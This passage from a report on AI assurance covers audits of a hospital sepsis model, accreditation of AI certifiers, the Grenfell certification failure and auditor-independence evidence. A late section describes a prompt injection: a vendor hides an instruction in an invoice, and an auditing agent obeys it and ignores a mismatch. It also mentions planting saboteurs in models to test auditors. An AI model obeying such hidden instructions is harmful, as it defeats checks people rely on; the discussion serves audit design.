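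The researchers screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about AI audits that treat integration as central. They distinguish three places where an auditor might look for trouble, each with a hospital example:

- between the parts of one system, such as formatting errors when patient records pass to a diagnostic model
- between a system and its surroundings, such as how doctors use its recommendations to decide whom to treat first
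- between two AI systems, such as a language model whose summaries of patients' records feed a second model that predicts risk

About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues conclude that the audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits, since most had no independent outside auditor and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, which the researchers link to outsiders' lack of access. Some presented results for a model as if they described the whole system. One was presented as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the model's performance.

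The review is dated 2026, but its findings are older because the researchers ran their searches in November 2024. They searched mainly academic databases, so they may have missed unpublished commercial audits. But the hospital can easily check any report for the confusion between model and system by looking for evidence that the auditor followed some real cases from the laboratory result to the nurse at the bedside.

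### When an opinion expires

An opinion describes a system at one time, and both the model and the ward will change. Under the nuclear guidance, approval of a tool that developers use to write safety software covers only one version. After any revision, someone must analyse what has changed and how much of the approval work to repeat.

For a learned model, a change to the training usually means repeating all of it. Adelard points out that retraining to correct one error can alter the model's behaviour on every input, and developers can so far predict the effect only for the simplest models. A system that keeps learning while in use is even harder to audit, because the auditor would have to show that every possible change was safe. The hospital should therefore ask for a version that stays fixed between audits.

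The auditor of the sepsis model could write these conditions into the report:

- The opinion lapses if the supplier retrains the model or the hospital changes the alarm setting.
- The hospital must ask the auditor for a review before it changes its laboratory equipment or record system, or uses the model on another kind of ward.
- The opinion is suspended if monitoring shows that performance has fallen below a stated level.
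- The opinion expires after 12 months in any case, because some changes will go unnoticed or unreported.

Twelve months is a matter of judgement, and a hospital whose patients or equipment change quickly would need a shorter period.

Monitoring can be slow to detect a drop in performance. A hospital that admits 1,000 adults a month, of whom one in 50 develops sepsis, sees about 60 cases in three months. Suppose the auditor suspends the opinion if the model catches fewer than 42 of them. If the model still catches 80% of cases on average, the auditor will suspend the opinion by mistake only about 2% of the time. If the rate has dropped to 60%, this rule will detect the drop about 93% of the time, but by then the model may have been missing extra cases for three months. The hospital should therefore also tell the auditor about changes in advance.

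Using the model also affects the data the hospital uses to monitor it. If a nurse responds to an alarm and a doctor gives antibiotics early, the patient may recover before anyone confirms sepsis, and the record will show a false alarm. If the model and the staff both miss a patient with sepsis, the record may show no case. To correct for this, the hospital can have clinicians review a random sample of records each quarter, including some from patients who had no alarm, without seeing the model's scores.

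## Does accreditation show that assurance providers are competent?

The hospital can review a sample of records each quarter to find out whether the sepsis model has got worse, but it has no similar way to find out whether its auditor was any good. An auditor who never asked a nurse about blood cultures could still have written a clear, confident report, and the hospital would have had no reason to doubt it. Accreditation is meant to solve this problem by having an authority with more expertise than the hospital assess the auditor. The most developed form of accreditation in AI is for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, and UKAS granted the first such accreditation only in 2025.

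### Following a certificate up the chain

Accelleo, a British AI company that serves the defence sector, gained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in May 2026, according to BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026). To judge the certificate's value, a customer has to trace it through three standards, which UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes.

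Accelleo has to meet ISO/IEC 42001, which covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. BSI, as the certifier, has to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It also has to meet the extra requirements for AI in ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). An accreditation body checks that the certifier meets both standards. Both UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body have accredited BSI for this work, so the customer should look at which of them the certificate names.

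Suppose the supplier of the sepsis model wants the same certificate. It first writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and defines what the certificate will cover. The certifier then follows a fixed cycle. NABCB, India's accreditation body, quotes the rules at length in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist for certifiers that apply to it.

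| Step | What the certifier does |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Reads the supplier's AI policy, risk assessment and other documents, and decides whether the supplier is ready for a full audit |
| Stage 2 | Interviews staff, watches them work and inspects records, to see whether the supplier follows its own policies and procedures |
| Decision | People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant the certificate |
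| First and second years | Carries out a surveillance audit each year, usually narrower than stage 2, with the first no more than 12 months after the decision |
| Third year | Carries out a recertification audit of the whole system before the certificate expires |

If the auditors find a serious failing, which the standards call a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that the supplier has corrected it before granting the certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the supplier's plan for correcting it, so a newly certified supplier may still have known minor faults in its management.

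It may also have unknown ones, because auditors inspect a sample of the records. They have to tell the supplier so at the closing meeting and repeat it in the report. Suppose the supplier's policy requires a clinician to approve every update to the model, and staff skipped the approval for four of last year's 40 updates. An auditor who picks eight updates at random will miss all four with probability

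(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39

so even a careful auditor has about a two-in-five chance of seeing a perfect record. A good auditor would improve the odds by choosing the updates that look most hurried, which takes some knowledge of how developers work.

### What an auditor has to know

ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to choose auditors who each have:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
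- four or more years of full-time practical work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that included audits of AI management systems
- experience from at least ten days of auditing, or three full audits, of management systems of some kind within the past five years, gained under supervision
- up-to-date knowledge of AI and auditing

The team as a whole needs broader knowledge, including of machine learning, data quality, bias and impact assessment. It must also be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that allowed it. The certifier can bring in a technical expert to advise the team, but the expert may not act as an auditor.

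These requirements exclude a generalist who has only read about AI, but they are modest. Twenty-four hours is three working days. The year of experience need only be "related to AI systems", and the clause does not require the auditor to have built or tested one. Someone with four years in data protection might know how a supplier should handle patients' records but have little idea how to judge a validation study.

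How much an auditor's knowledge of statistics matters depends on the task. A management-system auditor has to check that the supplier has a sound procedure for measuring how many sepsis cases the model catches, and that the supplier follows it. The auditor does not have to take the measurement, but checking the procedure is hard to separate from judging the test itself. Suppose the supplier's file contains a test report with 1,000 scores, which are hourly scores for the same 50 patients. An auditor who knew little statistics would see that the supplier had run the required test and accept the report. One who knew more would see that the procedure had failed to prevent a poor test, which is a management failure as well as a statistical one.

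Team leaders must meet all of these requirements and must also have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management-system audits. They should have learned the work in supervised audits under someone who has already conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because hardly anyone could meet this last condition when the standard was published in 2025, a transition rule lets certifiers accept three audits of information-security management instead, until the end of 2027 at the latest.

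Until 2028, the leader of an accredited audit may have gained this auditing experience on systems that had nothing to do with AI. A rule like this was unavoidable, and information-security auditors know how to examine access controls, logs and risk registers. But they have had less reason to check whether a model's predictions are good, or whether it treats groups of patients differently.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to give the supplier the names of the audit team in advance and, if the supplier asks, background information on each member. The hospital has no such right, but it can ask the supplier to pass the information on.

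Individual auditors can also be certified. PECB (2026), a company that certifies individuals, reports that in August 2026 it became the first body UKAS had accredited to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems. This accreditation uses a different standard, ISO/IEC 17024, and fits the UK government's decision to build up AI assurance as a profession. A certificate gives an employer some evidence that a person has learned what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but recognising when a company falls short of those requirements takes more than knowing them.

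### When the certifier has to say no

Accreditation also requires certifiers to turn down some work. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, since it would later be auditing its own advice. It also may not carry out their internal audits, and the standard explicitly forbids calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment" to get around this. It can teach public courses if they contain only generic information. During an audit, it can point out that a procedure needs improvement but not recommend a particular solution. The certifier still takes a fee from the company it audits, which raises a separate question about its independence.

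ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to ask the client, before the audit, whether it will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, on grounds of confidentiality. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until they agree on access.

This rule stops a certifier from quietly auditing only what the client is willing to show, a protection that many buyers of AI audits lack. However, it depends on the certifier's judgement of what is adequate. If the sepsis supplier refused to show any patient records, one certifier might accept the written procedures for collecting them, while another might insist on checking the procedures against some real records. The standards do not require the certificate to state what information the client withheld, so the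 hospital should ask the supplier what the auditors did not see.

### A certificate for the company

Every certificate for an AI management system must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The supplier may mention the certificate on its website, but may not put the certifier's mark on the sepsis model or its packaging, or otherwise suggest that the certifier has approved the model. The certifier must also be insured for harm that follows from organisational failings it should have caught, which the standard distinguishes from product liability.

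Facewatch, which provides live facial recognition to British shops, illustrates the difference. Its certificate covers its alerting service, its database of people to watch for and its wider use of AI tools, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch gains responsible AI certification for retail facial recognition platform*. The auditors, Tempo Audits, found no nonconformities and called the company's AI governance "mature". Facewatch's chief executive presented the certificate as independent evidence that the company manages its technology through an audited framework, which is a fair description.

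A shopper wrongly stopped by a guard would want to know how often the system picks out the wrong person. A well-run management system should lead Facewatch to measure this, and the auditors may have seen the figure, but it is not on the certificate. Facewatch could follow excellent procedures and still accept an error rate that the shopper would find outrageous. A retailer would have to check separately whether Tempo Audits is accredited for this standard.

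Press coverage often confuses assurance about a company with assurance about its products. When the certifier ISOQAR gained its accreditation, Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) described it as offering manufacturers assurance that "their AI systems" meet recognised governance benchmarks. A hospital purchaser reading quickly could easily take that to mean that someone had tested the systems.

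### The UKAS pilot

UKAS had to learn this work at the same time as the certifiers. BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024) reports that six certifiers had applied to join the UKAS pilot by July 2024, while UKAS was still deciding what its own assessors needed to know. UKAS set up a technical advisory committee and hired specialists on contract. By September 2025, seven certifiers were close to completion and 12 more were working on their applications.

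An important part of the process was the "witnessed assessments" that UKAS described in the UK, the United States, China and India, in which its assessors watch a certifier's auditors audit a client. This is much better evidence of competence than a CV. However, auditors know when an assessor is watching and may take more care than usual, a weakness that also affects tests of AI models.

The rest of an accreditation relies more on documents. In the Indian checklist, for example, the certifier lists which of its own documents addresses each clause, and the accreditation body's assessors mark whether that document complies. Assessors can find a missing procedure this way, but they are less likely to notice that nobody follows a written one.

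UKAS granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI, which BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025. At least three other certifiers have followed:

- ISOQAR, whose accreditation the trade press reported in March 2026
- LRQA
- TÜV NORD, which UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body assessed jointly to save time

The pilot is over, and UKAS now handles new applications as part of its ordinary work. Its website lists accredited certifiers and is a more reliable place than a press release for buyers to check whether a certifier is accredited.

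UKAS granted the first accreditation about 16 months after receiving the first six applications, which suggests that it did not approve them without scrutiny. Some of the delay probably occurred because ISO/IEC did not finish the standard for certifiers until 2025.

### Do accredited auditors find the faults?

Everything so far concerns what auditors bring to an audit, such as years of experience, hours of training and written procedures. But the hospital cares whether an accredited team would notice that staff had skipped the approval of four updates, and whether a second team would reach the same conclusion.

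UKAS predicted in *Artificial Intelligence*, written before ISO/IEC 42006 was finished, that the standard would make certifications "comparable and reproducible". This could be tested by having two accredited certifiers independently assess the same company, but there seems to be no published study that has done so for AI management systems. Singapore's pilot did not make this comparison for technical testing either.

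A study of this kind would have to compare more than the final decisions. Suppose two certifiers each pass 95% of applicants, and do it by drawing lots. They will still agree

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of the time. An impressive rate of agreement could therefore come from auditors who had not looked at anything. Researchers would learn more by comparing the lists of nonconformities, and most of all by planting known failings in a set of company records and counting how many each team found. AI researchers already test auditors of models like this. In Anthropic's exercise with planted saboteurs, one experienced reader found what an automated agent's summaries had missed. Skill made the difference there, and it is not obvious that three days of training would supply it.

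The evidence people cite about competence in AI assurance is less direct. Groves and colleagues' 15 interviews show how practitioners see their field, including their disagreement about what "audit" means and their worry that standards narrow the work. That disagreement makes it hard to write an examination everyone would accept. But the interviews record opinions about competence from a small group with an interest in the subject, and nobody tested whether the interviewees could find a fault.

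*Risky Analysis*, a 2023 report by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools from governments and international organisations. It found what it called faulty fixes in seven of them (38%). These included SHAP and LIME, explanation methods whose weaknesses Rudin and others describe, and the use of the four-fifths hiring rule outside the American employment practice it was written for.

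The figure counts published guidance, so it doesn't measure the share of auditors who are incompetent or of audits that are wrong. A tool could also be counted for recommending a method that has legitimate uses. The figure is still relevant to competence, because an auditor could follow an official tool exactly and use SHAP to conclude, wrongly, that insulin causes kidney disease. Accreditation is good at establishing that auditors follow a recognised method, but poor at showing whether they know when the method is unsuitable.

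### Grenfell Tower

British construction had a similar chain of laboratories, certifiers and accreditation, and it failed. In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The cladding and most of the insulation behind it were combustible. Their manufacturers could show builders test results and certificates, and some of the most important certificates came from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which UKAS had accredited.

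One product was Kooltherm K15, an insulation board made by Kingspan and used on parts of the tower. According to Inside Housing's *BRE ends relationship with Kingspan following Grenfell Inquiry*, the public inquiry heard that K15 was part of a cladding system that passed a fire test in 2005. The outer panels in that test were cement fibre, which does not burn. The result applied only to an exact copy of the system, but Kingspan marketed K15 for high-rise buildings in general. It also changed the product's chemical formula shortly after the test. A 2007 test of a different system, which one account called a "raging inferno", stayed private until the inquiry released it.

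Each of these failings has a close equivalent in AI. A supplier could test the sepsis model in one application and sell it for another, retrain it after the test, or publish only the tests the model passed. These failings can occur even when people can explain how the product works, as they did with insulation, which is far easier to explain than a neural network.

The certifier, the BBA, should have caught the problem with K15. Inside Housing's *UK certification body for construction products has accreditation suspended* (2026) cites evidence that the BBA's certificate for K15 was "inaccurate and misleading", partly because the BBA had extrapolated from other products instead of obtaining the original test data. A government official warned the BBA about an error in the certificate in 2014 and called the error a serious safety matter.

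The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers' dishonest strategies had succeeded largely because the BBA was incompetent, failed to keep to its own system of checks and was willing to accommodate customers. It also found that UKAS's assessments had lacked rigour and had relied too much on the candour and cooperation of the organisations being assessed.

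The BBA case is the most serious evidence against treating accreditation as proof of competence. The BBA had the procedures and UKAS had checked them, but accreditation did not reveal that staff were certifying products without the test data they needed. UKAS might fairly reply that the events are old and that it has since changed how it works, and its witnessed audits for ISO/IEC 42001 are a better check than a document review. But an AI certifier, like a construction certifier, can mislead an assessor by showing its best files. AI certification is also newer, so assessors have less experience of what poor work looks like.

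The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator itself assess products and issue certificates, with the test results attached, and that manufacturers be required to hand over a product's full testing history. The government has moved slowly. Its white paper of February 2026 proposed minimum transparency requirements for certification and a national regulator with powers to demand test information. In November 2026 ministers were still considering responses, and there was no single construction products regulator, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026).

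The sepsis supplier's certificate would be more useful to the hospital under a rule like the one on testing history, because a supplier that had to disclose every test of every version could not show only its best result. The standards for certifying AI management systems do not require suppliers to disclose this to customers.

### When UKAS suspends a certifier

On 26 February 2026, UKAS suspended all of the BBA's accreditations, including the one for certifying management systems under ISO/IEC 17021, the series that governs certificates for AI management. The BBA at first told customers that the issues were administrative, arose from a change in its corporate structure and had nothing to do with its competence. It later added in *Temporary suspension of UKAS accreditation* (2026) that UKAS had asked it to confirm that the suspension was relevant to all of its accredited activity. UKAS said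 in *United Kingdom Accreditation Service statement on BBA suspension* (2026) that it does not suspend accreditation for minor administrative or procedural reasons.

The public cannot settle this disagreement, because UKAS's contracts with the bodies it accredits forbid it to disclose its reasons. UKAS can, however, give relevant findings to regulators and government departments where public safety is at stake. Most suspensions end within three months, and UKAS set 25 November 2026 as the latest end date for this one. The BBA was still suspended on 6 August, according to NFRC's *BBA Release FAQ Guidance as UKAS Suspension Continues* (2026).

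The suspension shows that UKAS will act against a well-known certifier even when the disruption is large. It is harder to tell how often UKAS finds the certifiers that should be suspended. UKAS has granted nearly 3,000 accreditations and carries out 37,000 days of assessment a year, an average of about 12 days for each. Fewer than 20 accredited bodies, or less than 1%, were under a suspension imposed by UKAS. This could mean that nearly all accredited bodies are competent, or that 12 days a year is not enough to find the ones that aren't.

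A suspended certifier may keep working but cannot issue new certificates under UKAS accreditation. Its existing accredited certificates remain valid until they expire. If UKAS treated an AI certifier the same way, the sepsis supplier could keep showing the hospital a valid certificate without mentioning that its certifier had been suspended. UKAS lists suspended bodies in *Organisations under sanction*, so the hospital should look up the certifier there before it buys the model and again at each yearly surveillance audit.

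## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

The hospital can check whether an auditor is accredited, but an accredited auditor may still have reasons to be lenient with the supplier. The Grenfell inquiry found that the BBA had been willing to accommodate its customers. If the supplier of the sepsis model chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor's next job depends on a company that wants a favourable report.

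### Where the pressure comes from

At least six things can bias an auditor, and a rule against one may do nothing about the others:

- Fees: the supplier may provide a large share of the auditor's income. In other fields, a common warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees from one client.
- Repeat work: even an auditor whose fee is fixed in advance may hope for next year's contract.
- Consulting: an auditor that also sells advice to the supplier has more income to lose. ISO/IEC 42006 bans this, but only for certifiers.
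- Staff moves: the auditor's staff may hope for a job with the supplier, or may have worked there and still own its shares.
- Scope and publication: the supplier may decide which wards the auditor tests, and whether anyone else sees the report.
- Shared tools: an auditor who relies on the supplier's logs, test software or AI model may repeat the supplier's mistakes without any wish to please it.

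An auditor can feel pressure to please a developer without receiving any money from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outside assessors of the most capable models need the developer's cooperation to see the next model, so they may soften a finding to keep their access. It therefore concludes that a ban on fees that depend on the result is necessary but not enough.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

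The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays an audit firm, whose team visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the regulator.

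This system already had safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

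The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Central payment: a common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
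- Re-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust in chimney gases, the ordinary auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit and 19% in that band. Auditors had apparently been inventing figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked too good.

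The pattern held across all the pollutants.

| Readings within the limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors do not explain the change, because many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants under the reformed system.

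About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably responded because the regulator was more likely to act on truthful reports about them. It seldom issued its harshest penalties, a closure notice or an order to cut off electricity, to plants slightly over the limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

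The experiment cannot show which part of the reform worked. Assignment, central payment and re-checks began together at every reformed plant. The accuracy bonus began a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported at those plants then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately, so another change at the same time may explain the rise.

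Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, an auditor could still win work through a reputation for leniency. If the fee were too low, an honest auditor could not afford to take the measurements. A government that set up only a central fund for AI audits could not cite Gujarat as evidence that the fund would work.

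The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Who pays for factory audits

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) is a much larger study that looks at payment, repeat visits and training separately, although without an experiment. It analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked working conditions, such as child labour, working hours and blocked fire exits, on behalf of the brands that bought the factories' goods. The study compares different audits of the same factory and allows for factories' tendency to fix problems from one audit to the next.

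Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations. They reported:

- 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand
- 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before
- about one more violation for every seven additional training courses that the best-trained team member had taken

A graduate degree made no clear difference, but mixed-gender teams reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. The makeup of the team therefore mattered about as much as who paid for the audit.

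Nobody re-inspected these factories, so a lower violation count could mean a more lenient auditor or a better factory. A returning auditor might also leave out trivial violations for good reasons. Who paid was not random either, although the auditing company told the researchers that brands usually decided this and did not base it on a factory's record.

The 8% difference is small compared with the gap in Gujarat, where ordinary auditors reported about a third as many violations as the re-checks found. The figures are not directly comparable, because auditors paid by brands may also have missed many violations. But the power to choose the auditor may well matter more than who pays. A Gujarat plant could choose its auditor and dismiss a strict one, whereas the brand controlled most of the factory audits even when the factory paid.

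### Can anyone re-check an AI audit?

The Gujarat reform depended on someone being able to repeat the auditor's measurements. Some claims about AI are easy to check this way. A second firm could run version 3.2 of the sepsis model on the same 10,000 patient records and should get the same scores.

If the second firm collected new records, even two honest auditors would disagree by chance. Suppose the model really catches 75% of cases and each auditor has 200 cases. The standard error of the difference between their results is

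√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

so the results could easily be eight points apart. A bonus based on one such comparison would mostly reward luck. In Gujarat, the formula for accuracy pay averaged over nine pollutants. A fund for AI audits would have to average over many audits, or have the second firm repeat the test on the first firm's records and separately check how the first firm chose them.

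Other conclusions cannot be checked by repeating a measurement. If one auditor decides that the supplier manages risk adequately and another disagrees, the disagreement alone does not show who is right. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever employs the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. Researchers already do this when they plant faults in language models for auditors to find. A regulator could pay auditors partly according to how well they find planted faults, although they might then become good at finding only the kinds of fault that regulators plant. The supplier would also have to help insert the fault, and could warn the auditor.

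Random assignment is harder for AI too. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and together they offered more audits than the reformed plants needed. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessment of the most capable models, and many specialise in one kind of risk. A random draw could easily send an expert on biological weapons to examine cyber security. A regulator could instead draw from a list of qualified teams and assign each for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for work in which the auditor first has to learn the client's books.

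The effect on pollution is the least certain to carry over to AI audits, because the regulator could have the plants' electricity cut off. An honest audit of the sepsis model will protect patients only if the hospital or a regulator is willing to stop its use.

### Other ways to pay and oversee auditors

AI assessors currently live mainly on philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Each alternative has its own weakness.

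| Remedy | What it removes | What it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy: all suppliers pay into a fund that pays auditors | Dependence on one client's fee | Pressure from whoever runs the fund, especially if the industry does |
| A regulator assigns the auditor | Shopping for a lenient auditor, and hope of repeat work from the client | A wish to please the regulator |
| An insurer pays | Dependence on the supplier | Neglect of harms for which nobody can claim |
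| The buyer pays | Dependence on the supplier | Trouble getting access, and reluctance to find fault with something already bought |
| Rotation | Familiarity, and the prospect of a permanent client | Auditors who know the system less well |
| Cooling-off periods | Jobs as a reward for leniency | A shortage of qualified auditors |
| A body inspects auditors | Confidence that nobody will notice poor work | Capture of that body by auditors, AI companies or a government |

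*Frontier AI Auditing* focuses most on payment by insurers or regulators. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money on claims, so it wants an accurate audit. Two of the paper's many co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, but the argument is reasonable for the sepsis model, whose failures could lead to claims from patients. The paper accepts that insurance is less suited to the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most capable models. It recommends no payment model because the evidence is so limited, but in January 2026 it called for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year.

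The factory study and research on credit ratings give some support for having the buyer pay the auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. With AI, however, 50 hospitals might each have to pay for an audit of the same sepsis model. They could share one audit, but that would again raise the question of who runs the common fund.

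Rotation alone looks like a weak remedy, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop the false reports. After the energy company Enron collapsed, three former heads of the US financial regulator spoke in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Short and colleagues recommend the cheaper option of rotating individual auditors within a firm, so that the firm keeps its records and experience of the client.

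A strict cooling-off period could exclude many of the people who best understand the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting recent employees of an AI company do narrow technical tasks on an audit, but not lead it. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and other auditors should disclose any they own. This is awkward for former employees of private companies, who may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

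Changing who pays would not stop a company from limiting what the auditor examines or publishes. The standard terms that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes could help prevent such limits if they replaced the confidential contracts that AI developers now negotiate with each evaluator.

After Enron and other accounting scandals, the US Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise them. The PCAOB sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their audits, and can fine them or bar them from auditing those companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar non-profit body for AI, with standards that governments approve. To help prevent the AI and auditing industries from controlling it, many of its board members would come from outside both, and several governments could appoint members.

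Most usefully, the proposal would let the body have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This comes closest to Gujarat's re-checks and would provide the missing evidence on whether two auditors of the same AI system reach the same conclusion. If the body mainly read auditors' paperwork, it could repeat the mistake UKAS made with the BBA.

### Grading independence

All these remedies concern people and money. An auditor with no financial tie to the supplier can still fail by using an AI model with the same blind spots as the system being audited. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. They cover who controls the auditor ("party"), the technical components an AI system depends on, including its underlying model, tools and safety filters ("substrate"), and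 how hard the records would be to falsify ("evidence").

| Grade | Party | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | Same model, tools and hosting | The AI system's own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the system cannot alter but its operator can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records, with an outside witness who can expose later changes |
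| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records from a secure enclave or an equivalent |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If a company will not disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the opinion.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to compare its purchase orders with its invoices and flag any that do not match. A dishonest vendor hides an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to ignore a mismatch, and the agent obeys. An outside firm then audits the invoices with its own AI agent, built on the same family of models. That agent reads the same instruction and will probably obey it too. The company now has a clean report from an external auditor, although the second check added almost nothing.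 Even with tamper-evident records, this audit gets grade 0 because the two agents share a model family.

An internal team using different models, some fixed rules and records from an enclave would get grade 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how each audit would do on faults the first agent missed:

- Outside firm, same model family: its agent catches about 10% of them and the firm reports 90% of what it catches, so the company hears about 9%.
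- Internal team, different models: its checks catch about 86% and the team reports 60% of what it catches, so the company hears about 52%.

These percentages are calculated from assumed values, not from tests of real auditors. Under those assumptions, the internal team does better unless it suppresses about nine in ten of the faults it finds. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to doubts about the team's honesty, but it still depends on assuming that models from one family nearly always fail together.

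Adding more AI auditors helps less than one might expect. If the errors of *n* auditors have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, were worth about two independent votes. By the formula, that is a correlation of about 0.44, so buying models from different vendors reduces the problem but does not remove it. This is the same difficulty that Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs. A fixed rule, such as rejecting any invoice whose total differs from the order, cannot obey a hidden instruction, but it catches only what its author thought of.

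The single grade can hide important differences. Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor who uses entirely different technology but relies on logs that the company's staff can rewrite. This audit also gets grade 1, yet it would miss every case in which someone had altered the logs. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore publish all three grades, and each important record would include a statement of what it covers, because an authentic log may still be incomplete.

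The scale for party may overrate outside auditors that the company pays. Gujarat's ordinary auditors were separate organisations paid by the plants, so they would score 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that such auditors report 90% of the faults they catch, but the ones in Gujarat reported only about a third as many violations as the re-checks found, perhaps partly because they never took some of the readings. If an outside AI auditor with different technology caught 86% of the missed faults but reported only a third of those, the company would learn of fewer than 30%, which is worse than the calculated result for the internal team.

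## What is the UK government building?

The UK government is trying to help a market of private AI assurance firms grow, and to improve their work through voluntary schemes. Anyone in Britain can call themselves an AI auditor without a licence, and the government has not created a supervisor for AI auditors like the one the US Congress set up for auditors after Enron. The policy dates from 2021, but most of the practical work began in 2026.

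### From justified trust to economic growth

The CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) set the original goal of "justified trust". A hospital may harm patients by trusting a bad sepsis model, or lose the benefit of a good one by rejecting it. To avoid both mistakes, someone has to reliably assess whether the model deserves trust and give doctors and managers the evidence in a form they can use. The CDEI listed six areas for action: demand for assurance, the market that supplies it, standards, professional skills, regulation and independent research.

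The CDEI also expected assurance to become an industry in its own right, as cyber security had. In 2019 the UK's cyber security industry employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. The commercial argument for assurance has since become more prominent. By 2024 the CDEI had become a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a study of the assurance market, that November. The study drew on an economic analysis, a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews, and focus groups with 35 members of the public.

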